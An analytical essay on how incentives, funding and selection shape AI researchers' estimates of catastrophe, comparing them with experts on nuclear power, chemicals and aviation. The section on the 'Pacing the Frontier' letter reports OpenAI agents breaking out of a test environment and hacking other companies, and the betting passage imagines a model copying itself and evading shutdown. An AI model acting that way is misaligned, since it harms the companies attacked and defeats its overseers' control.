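Anonymity helps only when people would otherwise misreport their estimates. AI Impacts told the people it invited to its survey that it would anonymise the results, so they had little reason to shade their answers to please an employer. But people who have talked themselves into an estimate will give the same answer anonymously.

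Public statements are more open to distortion. Hindustan Times reports Jacob Coxon's claim that senior researchers tone down their fears for the press. This is one person's account of private conversations, and he wants people to be alarmed. But Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Hubinger also said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Evidently, at least some employees can say such things under their own names.

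People also choose whether to stay in a job. Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. A poll of the remaining staff could have shown less concern than one taken before the departures, even if nobody had changed their mind.

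### Industry and academia

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers in industry and academia both gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions. On the question about high-level machine intelligence, Grace and colleagues found that industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about good outcomes. Their median was 12.75% for an extremely good outcome, compared with 10% in academia, and 30% for a moderately good one, compared with 25%. The two groups had the same medians for every neutral or bad outcome, including 5% for the worst. Working in industry might make people more hopeful, or hopeful people might prefer to work there.

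Two groups can have the same median and still differ, because so many people answer exactly 5% or 10%. For example, both medians could be 5% even if 38% of academics and 48% of industry researchers gave at least 10%. The comparison may also rest on few people. Grace and colleagues looked up whether 369 sampled respondents worked in industry or academia. If the medians come from that sample and 70 of the 369 worked in industry, the difference in the share giving at least 10% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

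Researchers in industry were also less likely to reply. They were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, the largest imbalance the team found. Since 15% of all those invited took part, the response rate in industry was about

(0.15 × 0.61) / (0.15 × 0.61 + 0.85) = 9.7%.

Giving industry its proper weight wouldn't change the overall median, because the two sectors' medians are the same. The result would change only if the nine-tenths who didn't reply hold different views. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation, but the reason she gave had nothing to do with her views on extinction. She told Scientific American that she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who ask her to do more work.

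"Industry" is also a broad label that covers both an engineer at a bank and someone who trains models at Anthropic. Only the second has a large financial stake in AI.

Other surveys provide little further evidence. In Field's 2025 survey, people in industry agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, but only 14 respondents worked in industry, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors in which 72% were optimistic about where AI would end up and 17% were pessimistic, but the poll had no industry group for comparison.

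Bensinger's 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk is more suggestive. Respondents at OpenAI, where staff could hold equity, gave much lower estimates than those at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Equity might account for part of the difference, but the institute also attracted pessimists. The OpenAI respondents' median of 26% was still far above the typical conference author's estimate, so any equity they held had not made them complacent.

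Samuel Marks's impression is that the most senior staff at Anthropic are the most worried about AI catastrophe. This is the opposite of what one would expect if equity made people complacent, since senior staff presumably hold the most equity.

### Who pays for the surveys

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Open Philanthropy promotes effective altruism, and Scientific American reports that AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds.

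Among the magazine's critics, Thomas Dietterich complained about the questions, many of which he said came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies effective altruists' campaigns on AI, objected instead to effective altruism's influence. She said some people in AI were uncomfortable with the focus on existential risk, which they felt came at the expense of other issues, and that more of them were having second thoughts about letting the movement set the agenda.

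Katja Grace replied that if the criticism was that her team were effective altruists, it was "probably hard to head off". She said she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, and that views within AI Impacts varied more than people think. She also argued that at least one survey should ask researchers about existential risk.

Her reply reasonably answers the charge of bias, but it doesn't fully answer Weiss-Blatt. Funders influence which questions researchers ask, and a funder interested in privacy would have paid for a different survey. That influence affects how much attention extinction gets, which is a separate question from whether a respondent who wrote 5% believed it.

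The team also made it harder to favour a result by registering its analysis in advance and publishing the anonymised answers. These precautions only work if people check, and the table that appears to exaggerate the link between thought and worry was in both the preprint and the journal version.

Mitchell questioned the survey's choice of venues, which left out the two main conferences on AI ethics. Authors at those conferences may be less concerned about extinction, but including them would probably have made little difference. Adding 1,000 of them to the 20,000 authors on the mailing list would have lowered the share giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance from 57.8% to about 55%, assuming they replied at the usual rate and every reply put the chance below 5%.

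Open Philanthropy also funded the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project with sceptical and concerned participants, and had some influence over its design through staff recommendations. Yet the sceptics barely changed their views and the concerned group became less worried, which is not what a funder seeking to raise alarm would have wanted. But because the same funder supports both research teams, agreement between their findings is less reassuring than agreement between teams with unrelated funders.

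A joint survey would be a better response to the critics than any statement about funding. Dietterich and AI Impacts could each write a questionnaire, with half of the researchers randomly assigned to each.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Statements are harder to dismiss as talk when the speaker stands to lose something by making them. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked other companies, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories, all at companies building frontier models. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

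The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause. The letter contains no probability and doesn't mention extinction. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% could sign it, and so could someone who thinks slowing down will never be necessary but wants the option.

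The signatories' comments that the blogger thezvi collected in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* show this range. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that people must slow down "to survive", while his colleague Dean Ball said he didn't know whether or when slowing down would be needed. Nate Soares complained that the letter was "softpedaling" and that "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security breaches to human extinction. The vague wording helped the organisers collect signatures, but it also makes each signature less informative about what the signer believes.

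The number of signatures doesn't show how common concern is, either. According to figures thezvi quotes, based on LinkedIn's staff counts, 9.8% of staff at Anthropic signed, as did 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Many who didn't sign may not have heard of the letter, and some may have agreed with it but disliked open letters. Five days later Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324, so about 86% of those signatures were there on the first day. The organisers must have gathered most of them privately beforehand, so the total depends partly on whom they approached.

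Some people also risked little by signing. At Anthropic, the chief executive and several co-founders signed, so an employee who added her name was agreeing with her boss. That makes her signature weaker evidence that she was worried. Suppose that 30% of staff are seriously worried, and that 20% of them and 2% of the rest sign. A signatory then has an 81% chance of being worried. If the boss's signature leads 10% of the rest to sign instead of 2%, the chance falls to 46%.

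On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories (24%) were anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). They may have feared that signing would hurt their careers, or just valued their privacy. They got no public credit for signing, so they can't have done it to show off. The list also includes recruiters and sales staff, so not all the signatories have technical knowledge.

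OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies, which is weaker evidence than the signatures. Endorsing it committed them to nothing immediate, and any limits would also apply to their rivals. A company that sincerely feared the race but couldn't slow down alone without falling behind would want such limits, a predicament described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A market leader that wanted to hold back its competitors would want them too. Willison notes that Anthropic had recently not signed a letter supporting openly released models, and that Amodei had called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a competitor's outputs. Amodei gave security reasons for his position, but it also suits Anthropic commercially.

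A company gives up more by stopping work than by endorsing a letter. Axios reports that Sam Altman said the July breach forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. The pause suggests real concern, but a company whose agents have just hacked two other companies has legal and commercial reasons to pause, whatever it thinks about extinction.

### Resignations and lost equity

Coxon signed the letter and resigned about six weeks later. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for four months, and that staff must stay for six before their shares vest, or become theirs to keep. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. He still has equity in OpenAI, so he keeps some financial stake in the industry. Mills adds that others who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their shares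 had vested, so leaving would have cost them less money.

Kokotajlo gave up more when he left OpenAI in 2024. He wanted to stay free to criticise the company, and estimated that the equity he was forgoing was worth at least about 85% of his family's net worth. Getahun reported in Business Insider that people who left without signing a non-disparagement agreement could have lost vested equity, though Altman said the company had never enforced this. The loss Kokotajlo expected when he refused to sign is what matters for judging his sincerity, even if he never had to bear it.

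Such sacrifices are strong evidence against the idea that warnings about AI are just marketing. They don't prove sincerity, because people can value attention as well as money. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day.

A sacrifice also doesn't show how high someone's estimate is. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and stays at Anthropic, presumably because he thinks his work there helps. Someone who put it at 2% might resign because she couldn't bear to contribute to the risk. Whether people stay or leave depends on how they think their own work affects the risk and how much money they can afford to lose.

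Sincere people can still be wrong. Followers of failed doomsday prophets have also given up jobs and savings. Most of Coxon's colleagues stayed, although they had access to much the same evidence as he did.

Sacrifices can't show how common a view is, because only researchers who are worried about AI have an obvious way to make them. A worried researcher can resign and forfeit her shares, but one who sincerely thinks AI is safe keeps working and getting paid, as an indifferent or self-deceived researcher would. Someone who leaves and founds a company, as Ho did, doesn't become a symbol of confidence that AI is safe either.

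### Tests that would separate incentive from belief

| Test | If people are insincere | If incentives shape belief | If people choose jobs that fit their views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous instead of signed answers | Estimates change | No change | No change |
| Following people who change employer | Public estimates change at once, private ones don't | Private estimates drift over time | Neither changes |
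| Real stakes | People act on their private estimate | Estimates may shift once mistakes are expensive | People act on their stated estimate |

For the first test, a company's staff could all answer the same question, a random half with their names attached and the rest anonymously. People who don't trust promises of anonymity could each toss a coin in secret, say "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise answer truthfully whether their catastrophe estimate is at least 10%. A "yes" then doesn't show that the person's estimate is that high. If 70% say "yes", about 50 points come from heads and the other 20 from the half who answered truthfully, so about 40% of staff have estimates of at least 10%.

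The second test needs estimates from before people decide to change jobs. Suppose Tomasz answers anonymously every six months, leaves an AI company for a university, and raises his estimate of AI catastrophe from 2% to 8% over the next two years. He may be more willing to worry now that he has lost his equity, or his new colleagues may have persuaded him. It would help to follow people who move from universities to AI companies, and to compare people who kept their shares when they left a company with people who had none.

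Bets on extinction have an obvious flaw, since nobody can collect if it happens. The usual way round this is for the worried person to take the money first and repay it later if humanity survives. Suppose Wanjiru borrows $1,000 for ten years, the ordinary interest rate is 4%, and her chance of catastrophe in that time is p. She breaks even if she repays

$1,000 × 1.04¹⁰ / (1 − p).

That is $1,850 if p is 20% and $1,495 if p is 1%, or yearly interest of about 6.3% and 4.1%. Lenders charge borrowers rates that differ by more than this for ordinary reasons, so her willingness to pay 6% would be weak evidence of how much she fears extinction. Bets on earlier events, such as whether testers will report by 2030 that a model has copied itself and evaded shutdown, would pay out in time and be much easier to interpret.

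## Do specialists in other hazardous technologies see more risk or less?

Specialists in nuclear power and chemicals usually see less risk in them than the public does, but they worry more than the public about some hazards that attract little attention, such as radon. AI researchers expect much more benefit from AI than the public does, but the few available figures suggest they are no less worried about its worst outcomes. "Technical engagement" here means research specialty. Most of the older studies asked people to rate risks on a scale, so their results are not catastrophe estimates.

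### Ranking thirty hazards

*Rating the Risks*, by the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues, compared experts with three lay groups: students, members of the League of Women Voters, and members of the Active Club, a community service group of business and professional people. Everyone rated the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies. The students and League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, and the Active Club ranked it eighth. The experts rated nuclear power as much less risky than the lay groups did, but they rated surgery, swimming and X-rays as riskier.

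The groups seem to have understood "risk" differently. According to Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, the experts' scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the number of people each activity kills in a year, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups. Lay people also considered how bad a disaster could be. Almost 40% expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and that the odds against it were about 2,000,000 to 1 in a year with 100 reactors running. This death toll leaves out later deaths from cancer, which lay people may have counted.

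This difference matters for AI because a catastrophe estimate covers only the worst case. If an AI researcher scored risks by yearly deaths so far, she would place AI far below swimming, even if she thought AI had a 20% chance of killing everyone by 2100. Specialists' ratings of "risk" are therefore a poor guide to how likely they think a disaster is.

Experts also rate some hazards as riskier than the public does. *The perception gap* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2012) reports that most radiation experts rate nuclear power and nuclear waste as less risky than the public does, but medical X-rays and radon, a natural radioactive gas, as more risky. How risky a technology seems depends partly on trust in the people who manage it and on whether it offers a direct personal benefit, as X-rays do and nuclear waste doesn't. Ann Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* describes a 1987 US Environmental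 Protection Agency (EPA) study in which experts put indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of 31 environmental problems. In polls from around the same time, the public was most worried about chemical waste and water pollution.

### Scientists and nuclear waste

A much larger survey asked scientists, the public and environmentalists in Colorado and New Mexico about each stage of handling nuclear waste. The scientists were members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in fields from physics to medicine, and the environmentalists belonged to the Sierra Club. Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, report how many in each group saw "extreme" risk or "a lot of" risk:

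| Stage | Public (1,098 people) | Scientists (1,011) | Sierra Club (947) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing nuclear energy | 51.9% | 26.2% | 68.9% |
| Temporary storage | 58.7% | 31.1% | 67.4% |
| Transport | 65.4% | 28.1% | 71.1% |
| Permanent storage | 56.0% | 25.2% | 69.4% |

The scientists were about half as likely as the public to see serious risk. Most of them presumably didn't work on nuclear waste, so the gap has more to do with scientific training, or with the kind of people who become scientists, than with specialist knowledge. The scientists answered by post and the public by telephone, which could have slightly affected the results.

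The scientists saw less risk than the public did but wanted government action nearly as much. On a 1-to-10 scale of how critical it was to reduce the risks of radioactive waste, the scientists averaged 7.7 and the public 8.5.

Jenkins-Smith and colleagues treat Sierra Club members as better informed than the average citizen, yet the members saw more risk than the public, while the scientists saw less. People tend to join the Sierra Club because they already care about the environment, so their answers can't show how learning about nuclear waste affects opinion. The same problem may apply to alignment researchers, who may have entered the field because they were already worried about AI.

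Scientists also disagreed with one another. *Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) covers 1,011 scientists and engineers, who appear to be the same sample. It found that life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw more risk than those who worked for federal organisations or private laboratories, or as business consultants.

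Life scientists may know more about how radiation affects the body, while physicists and engineers may know more about how to contain it. But life scientists also objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented, so part of the disagreement may be about values. Alignment researchers and people who build AI systems could also disagree for both reasons.

### Toxicologists and chemicals

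Toxicologists study how substances cause harm, yet they are much less worried about chemicals than the public is. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, summarises a 1992 study by Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic that compared 170 American toxicologists with 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. *Intuitive Toxicology II*, by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, reports the results of repeating the survey in Canada with 150 toxicologists and 1,506 members of the public. For 36 of 38 hazards, the public was more likely than the toxicologists to choose "high risk".

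Part of this gap seems to come from real expertise. Toxicologists know that the danger of a substance depends on the dose, while many lay people treat chemicals as either safe or dangerous. Fewer than half of the Portland residents recognised that exposure to a carcinogen does not make a person likely to get cancer. Toxicologists' knowledge of such things is bound to make them worry less about traces of a chemical in food.

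It is harder to say who is right about animal studies. If a study finds that a chemical causes cancer in animals, 82% of the Canadian public but only 51% of toxicologists thought we could be reasonably sure that it would cause cancer in people. The toxicologists were themselves divided, and their answers varied by employer. This table shows the share who agreed in the American and Canadian surveys:

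| | Industry | Academia | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |

The difference appeared only when the animal study had found cancer. In Canada, between 68% and 72% of each group agreed with the more general claim that animals' reactions reliably predict people's. In the United States, toxicologists in industry were slightly more confident than the others in animal tests in general. One would expect people whose employers sell chemicals to trust animal tests in general but doubt a finding that a chemical causes cancer.

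Differences in experience could also explain the gap. Canadian toxicologists in industry had more experience with product testing and human subjects, and may have learned that tumours in heavily dosed rats often mean little for people. Slovic and colleagues warn that they can't separate the effect of an employer from the effect of such experience. The Canadian groups also had only 37 to 60 members each, so the 16-point gap between industry and academia has a margin of error of about 20 points.

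British surveys also found a difference between industry and academia, but a different pattern for government toxicologists. In 1994, 312 of the 857 members of the British Toxicology Society answered a similar questionnaire, and those in industry had more favourable attitudes to chemicals than academics did (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, 1996). The same team later put similar questions to 19 senior managers at a large British chemical company. The managers judged most chemical risks to be quite small, and their views resembled those of British toxicologists in industry and government, but not academics (Mertz, Slovic and Purchase, *Judgments of Chemical Risks*, 1998). American government toxicologists, by contrast, had sided with the academics on the animal-study question.

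"Government" probably covers jobs too different to have a single effect on risk estimates. A regulator's career may suffer if she misses a danger, while a scientist at a federal weapons laboratory works for the organisation that produces the waste. The 2023 AI Impacts survey found the same median estimate of AI catastrophe in industry and academia, so the industry effect seems weaker for AI, or the category "industry" is too broad to show it.

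### How strong is the expert–lay difference?

*Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) examined the nine studies that had compared how experts and the public judge risk. It found little evidence that the two groups judge risk differently, or that experts are more accurate.

The second conclusion is more secure. According to Wright and colleagues, the common belief that experts are more accurate rests on a single study, the one with 30 hazards. It had only 15 experts, who could hardly have specialized in all of the hazards, which included mountain climbing and spray cans. The researchers also didn't tell lay people that their ratings would be compared with death rates. For nuclear power, the "true" number of deaths was itself calculated from uncertain assumptions, so the experts' scores partly reflected agreement with other experts' work.

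That study doesn't clearly show that experts see less risk. The experts gave 26 of the 30 hazards higher scores than any lay group did. But people scored each hazard only relative to the one they considered safest, and the experts used a much wider range of numbers. A high score for smoking might mean that someone thought smoking was very dangerous or that they thought vaccinations were extremely safe.

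Most of the nine studies found that experts saw less risk than the public, so the claim that the two groups barely differ is less convincing. Among the exceptions, managers in North Sea oil and gas had views similar to the public's, and political risk analysts' ratings of countries closely matched those of students. Rowe and Wright object that experts also differ from the public in sex, age, education and other traits that affect how people see risk.

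Sex alone can't explain the gap between toxicologists and the public over chemicals. About 77% of the Canadian toxicologists were men, and female toxicologists tended to see more risk than male ones. But if women were 20 percentage points more likely than men to agree that a chemical that causes cancer in animals will do so in people, and half the public were women, the smaller share of women among toxicologists would explain only about five points of the 31-point gap. Education doesn't seem to explain much of it either, since college-educated Portland residents were only slightly more like the toxicologists than other residents were.

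In *Aviation Risk Perception* (2004), Thomson, Önkal and colleagues tried to meet the objection by comparing people with similar backgrounds. They asked 36 experienced Turkish army helicopter pilots and 28 trainees to rate the risk of 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100. All were men who had attended the same military academy, but the experienced pilots had flown an average of 2,412 hours and the trainees 55.

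The experienced pilots rated five of the 13 incidents, including lightning and bird strikes, significantly lower than the trainees did. They rated four of the others slightly higher and four slightly lower. Their average rating across all 13 was 59, compared with the trainees' 65. Their ratings also matched the true frequencies of the incidents better, so they seem to have learned from experience which dangers to worry about, and not just to worry less.

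But the pilots were about eleven years older than the trainees, and the experienced group excluded anyone who had quit after a bad scare or died in a crash. Pilots with more flying hours also chose riskier options in imagined scenarios, possibly because they were overconfident. Selection and overconfidence could both make experienced workers in a dangerous job seem less worried than the danger warrants.

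### AI researchers and the public

AI researchers differ from the public far more over benefits than over risks. Bao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public, and sorted people into five groups with similar patterns of answers. O’Donovan and colleagues give the shares:

| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
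| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

If "sceptical" means seeing high risks and low benefits, as the name suggests, then about 50% of scientists and 47% of the public see high risks (the sceptical and ambivalent groups combined), while about 62% of scientists and 26% of the public see high benefits (the positive and ambivalent groups combined). Scientists would then be about as likely as the public to see high risks and more than twice as likely to see high benefits. But only about 8% of the scientists invited took part, so the respondents may not be typical.

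O'Donovan and colleagues found much the same in their University College London survey. Researchers and the British public chose the same three leading harms (disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime), but 36% of the public doubted that AI could improve people's lives, compared with under 1% of researchers. The Pew Research Center's 2025 comparison of 1,013 AI experts with the American public also found the experts more optimistic, although both groups wanted more regulation. The scientists in Colorado and New Mexico had likewise rated the risk lower but strongly supported government action.

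None of these results shows what AI researchers think about extinction, because whether someone expects AI to be good on balance depends on both how likely they think each outcome is and how much they think it matters. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases but gives it a 10% chance of killing everyone might still call herself an optimist, because she thinks the good outcome is nine times as likely.

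In a rough comparison from the XPT, AI experts' median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was only one percentage point higher than that of college graduates who answered in percentages. But the public's estimate was far lower when people answered in a "1 in X" format. AI experts were therefore either slightly or vastly more worried than the public, depending on the format, unless the "1 in X" format would have lowered the experts' estimates just as much. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel also gave higher odds than the public did of an AI disaster less severe than extinction by 2050.

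These results reverse the pattern in nuclear power, where many lay people imagined far deadlier accidents than the engineers thought credible. The difference may come from the public rather than the experts. Slovic's respondents saw nuclear power as uncontrollable, unfamiliar and dreadful, but few people in 2022 had thought much about AI causing extinction. In that respect, AI was more like radon, which also worries specialists more than it worries the public.

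### Which specialists do alignment researchers resemble?

Someone might argue that worried AI researchers deserve special attention because specialists in a technology usually see less danger in it than other people do. This argument is most persuasive for people who build the systems, since their training and employers would be expected to reassure them. A warning of a meltdown is more surprising from a reactor engineer than from a campaigner. By the same reasoning, a warning from a capabilities researcher like Tomasz is more informative than one from an alignment researcher like Wanjiru.

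Alignment researchers are closer to toxicologists, since both look for harm as part of their job. In the British survey, 93% of toxicologists agreed that chemicals had improved health more than they had harmed it, and 74% thought people worried more than necessary about getting cancer from chemicals. Studying a hazard for a living is evidently not enough to make people alarmed, so the high estimates among alignment researchers need some other explanation. These researchers may have stronger evidence of danger, or their field may attract a different kind of person.

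British toxicologists mostly came from pharmacology, toxicology, biochemistry, chemistry or biology, and presumably few of them chose the field because they feared humanity would be poisoned. Concern about catastrophe is a common reason for going into AI alignment. Toxicologists may also be calmer because they can give rats different doses and find a level that seems harmless, whereas nobody has found a comparable safe level of AI capability.

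The comparison group also matters. Toxicologists look less worried than the public, but alignment researchers are compared with other AI researchers, so a fairer comparison would set toxicologists beside the chemists who develop new compounds. Barke and Jenkins-Smith's survey comes closest to this, and it found that life scientists saw more risk than physicists, chemists and engineers did. By that standard, it is quite ordinary for alignment researchers to be more worried than their colleagues.

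It is also hard to say how unusual worried specialists are, because researchers have surveyed few professions in this way and the same people ran many of the surveys. Slovic helped conduct the study of 30 hazards, all three surveys of toxicologists and the survey of managers. If the questions in these studies tended to make experts look calm, the results from different countries would share that flaw.

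Some people may tend to see more risk in any hazard. Among the Canadian toxicologists, ratings of almost any two hazards were positively correlated, including nuclear power and street drugs (0.32). Those who saw more risk in general also judged an unnamed chemical to be more toxic after reading the same technical summary, though the correlation was only 0.24. Surveys of AI researchers could test for this tendency by asking about a few unrelated hazards. If alignment researchers also rated nuclear power and food additives as unusually risky, part of their worry about AI would probably come from temperament.

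### Did events settle any of these disagreements?

Later events have rarely settled disagreements between experts and the public. No reactor accident has killed anything like 10,000 people at once, but this is only weak evidence for the experts. If a member of the League of Women Voters expected a disaster on that scale once a century, her estimate would still imply a 64% chance of none in 45 years. The Reactor Safety Study's odds would make that outcome practically certain, so the record favours the study over her view by a factor of only about 1.6. Cancer deaths years after an accident are harder to compare with the estimates, because doctors usually can't tell whether the accident caused a particular case.

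In the early 1990s, British politicians selectively quoted expert predictions to calm public fears about eating beef from herds infected with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease". People later died of the human form of the disease, and Wright and colleagues say the experts had predicted the number of deaths poorly. This shows that experts can fail on a new hazard, but not that the public would have predicted the deaths better. Testing that would have required numerical estimates from both groups beforehand.

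Researchers can directly test the accuracy of risk estimates for common causes of death. In a 2002 study, Wright and colleagues asked life insurance underwriters and students to estimate how likely various events were to kill people. Both groups overestimated the risks, and the underwriters did no better than the students when estimating probabilities directly. The underwriters were slightly better at judging how many times deadlier one event was than another.

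Underwriters seldom learn whether a particular risk judgement was right, since an applicant may die 20 years into a 25-year policy. During training, their seniors mark them on how closely their judgements match those of experienced underwriters. This training produces agreement whether or not the seniors are accurate. A new alignment researcher who learns what to worry about from older colleagues faces the same problem.

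Helicopter pilots get much better information. After an accident, a committee visits the site, estimates how far pilot error, equipment and maintenance contributed, and sends a report to every unit. Thomson and colleagues argue that such reports can make up for the rarity of accidents because the risks stay fairly constant, so the chance of a hydraulic failure this year is a good guide to next year's. AI researchers could learn from incident investigations in the same way, but the systems change so quickly that a lesson from one model may not apply to the next.
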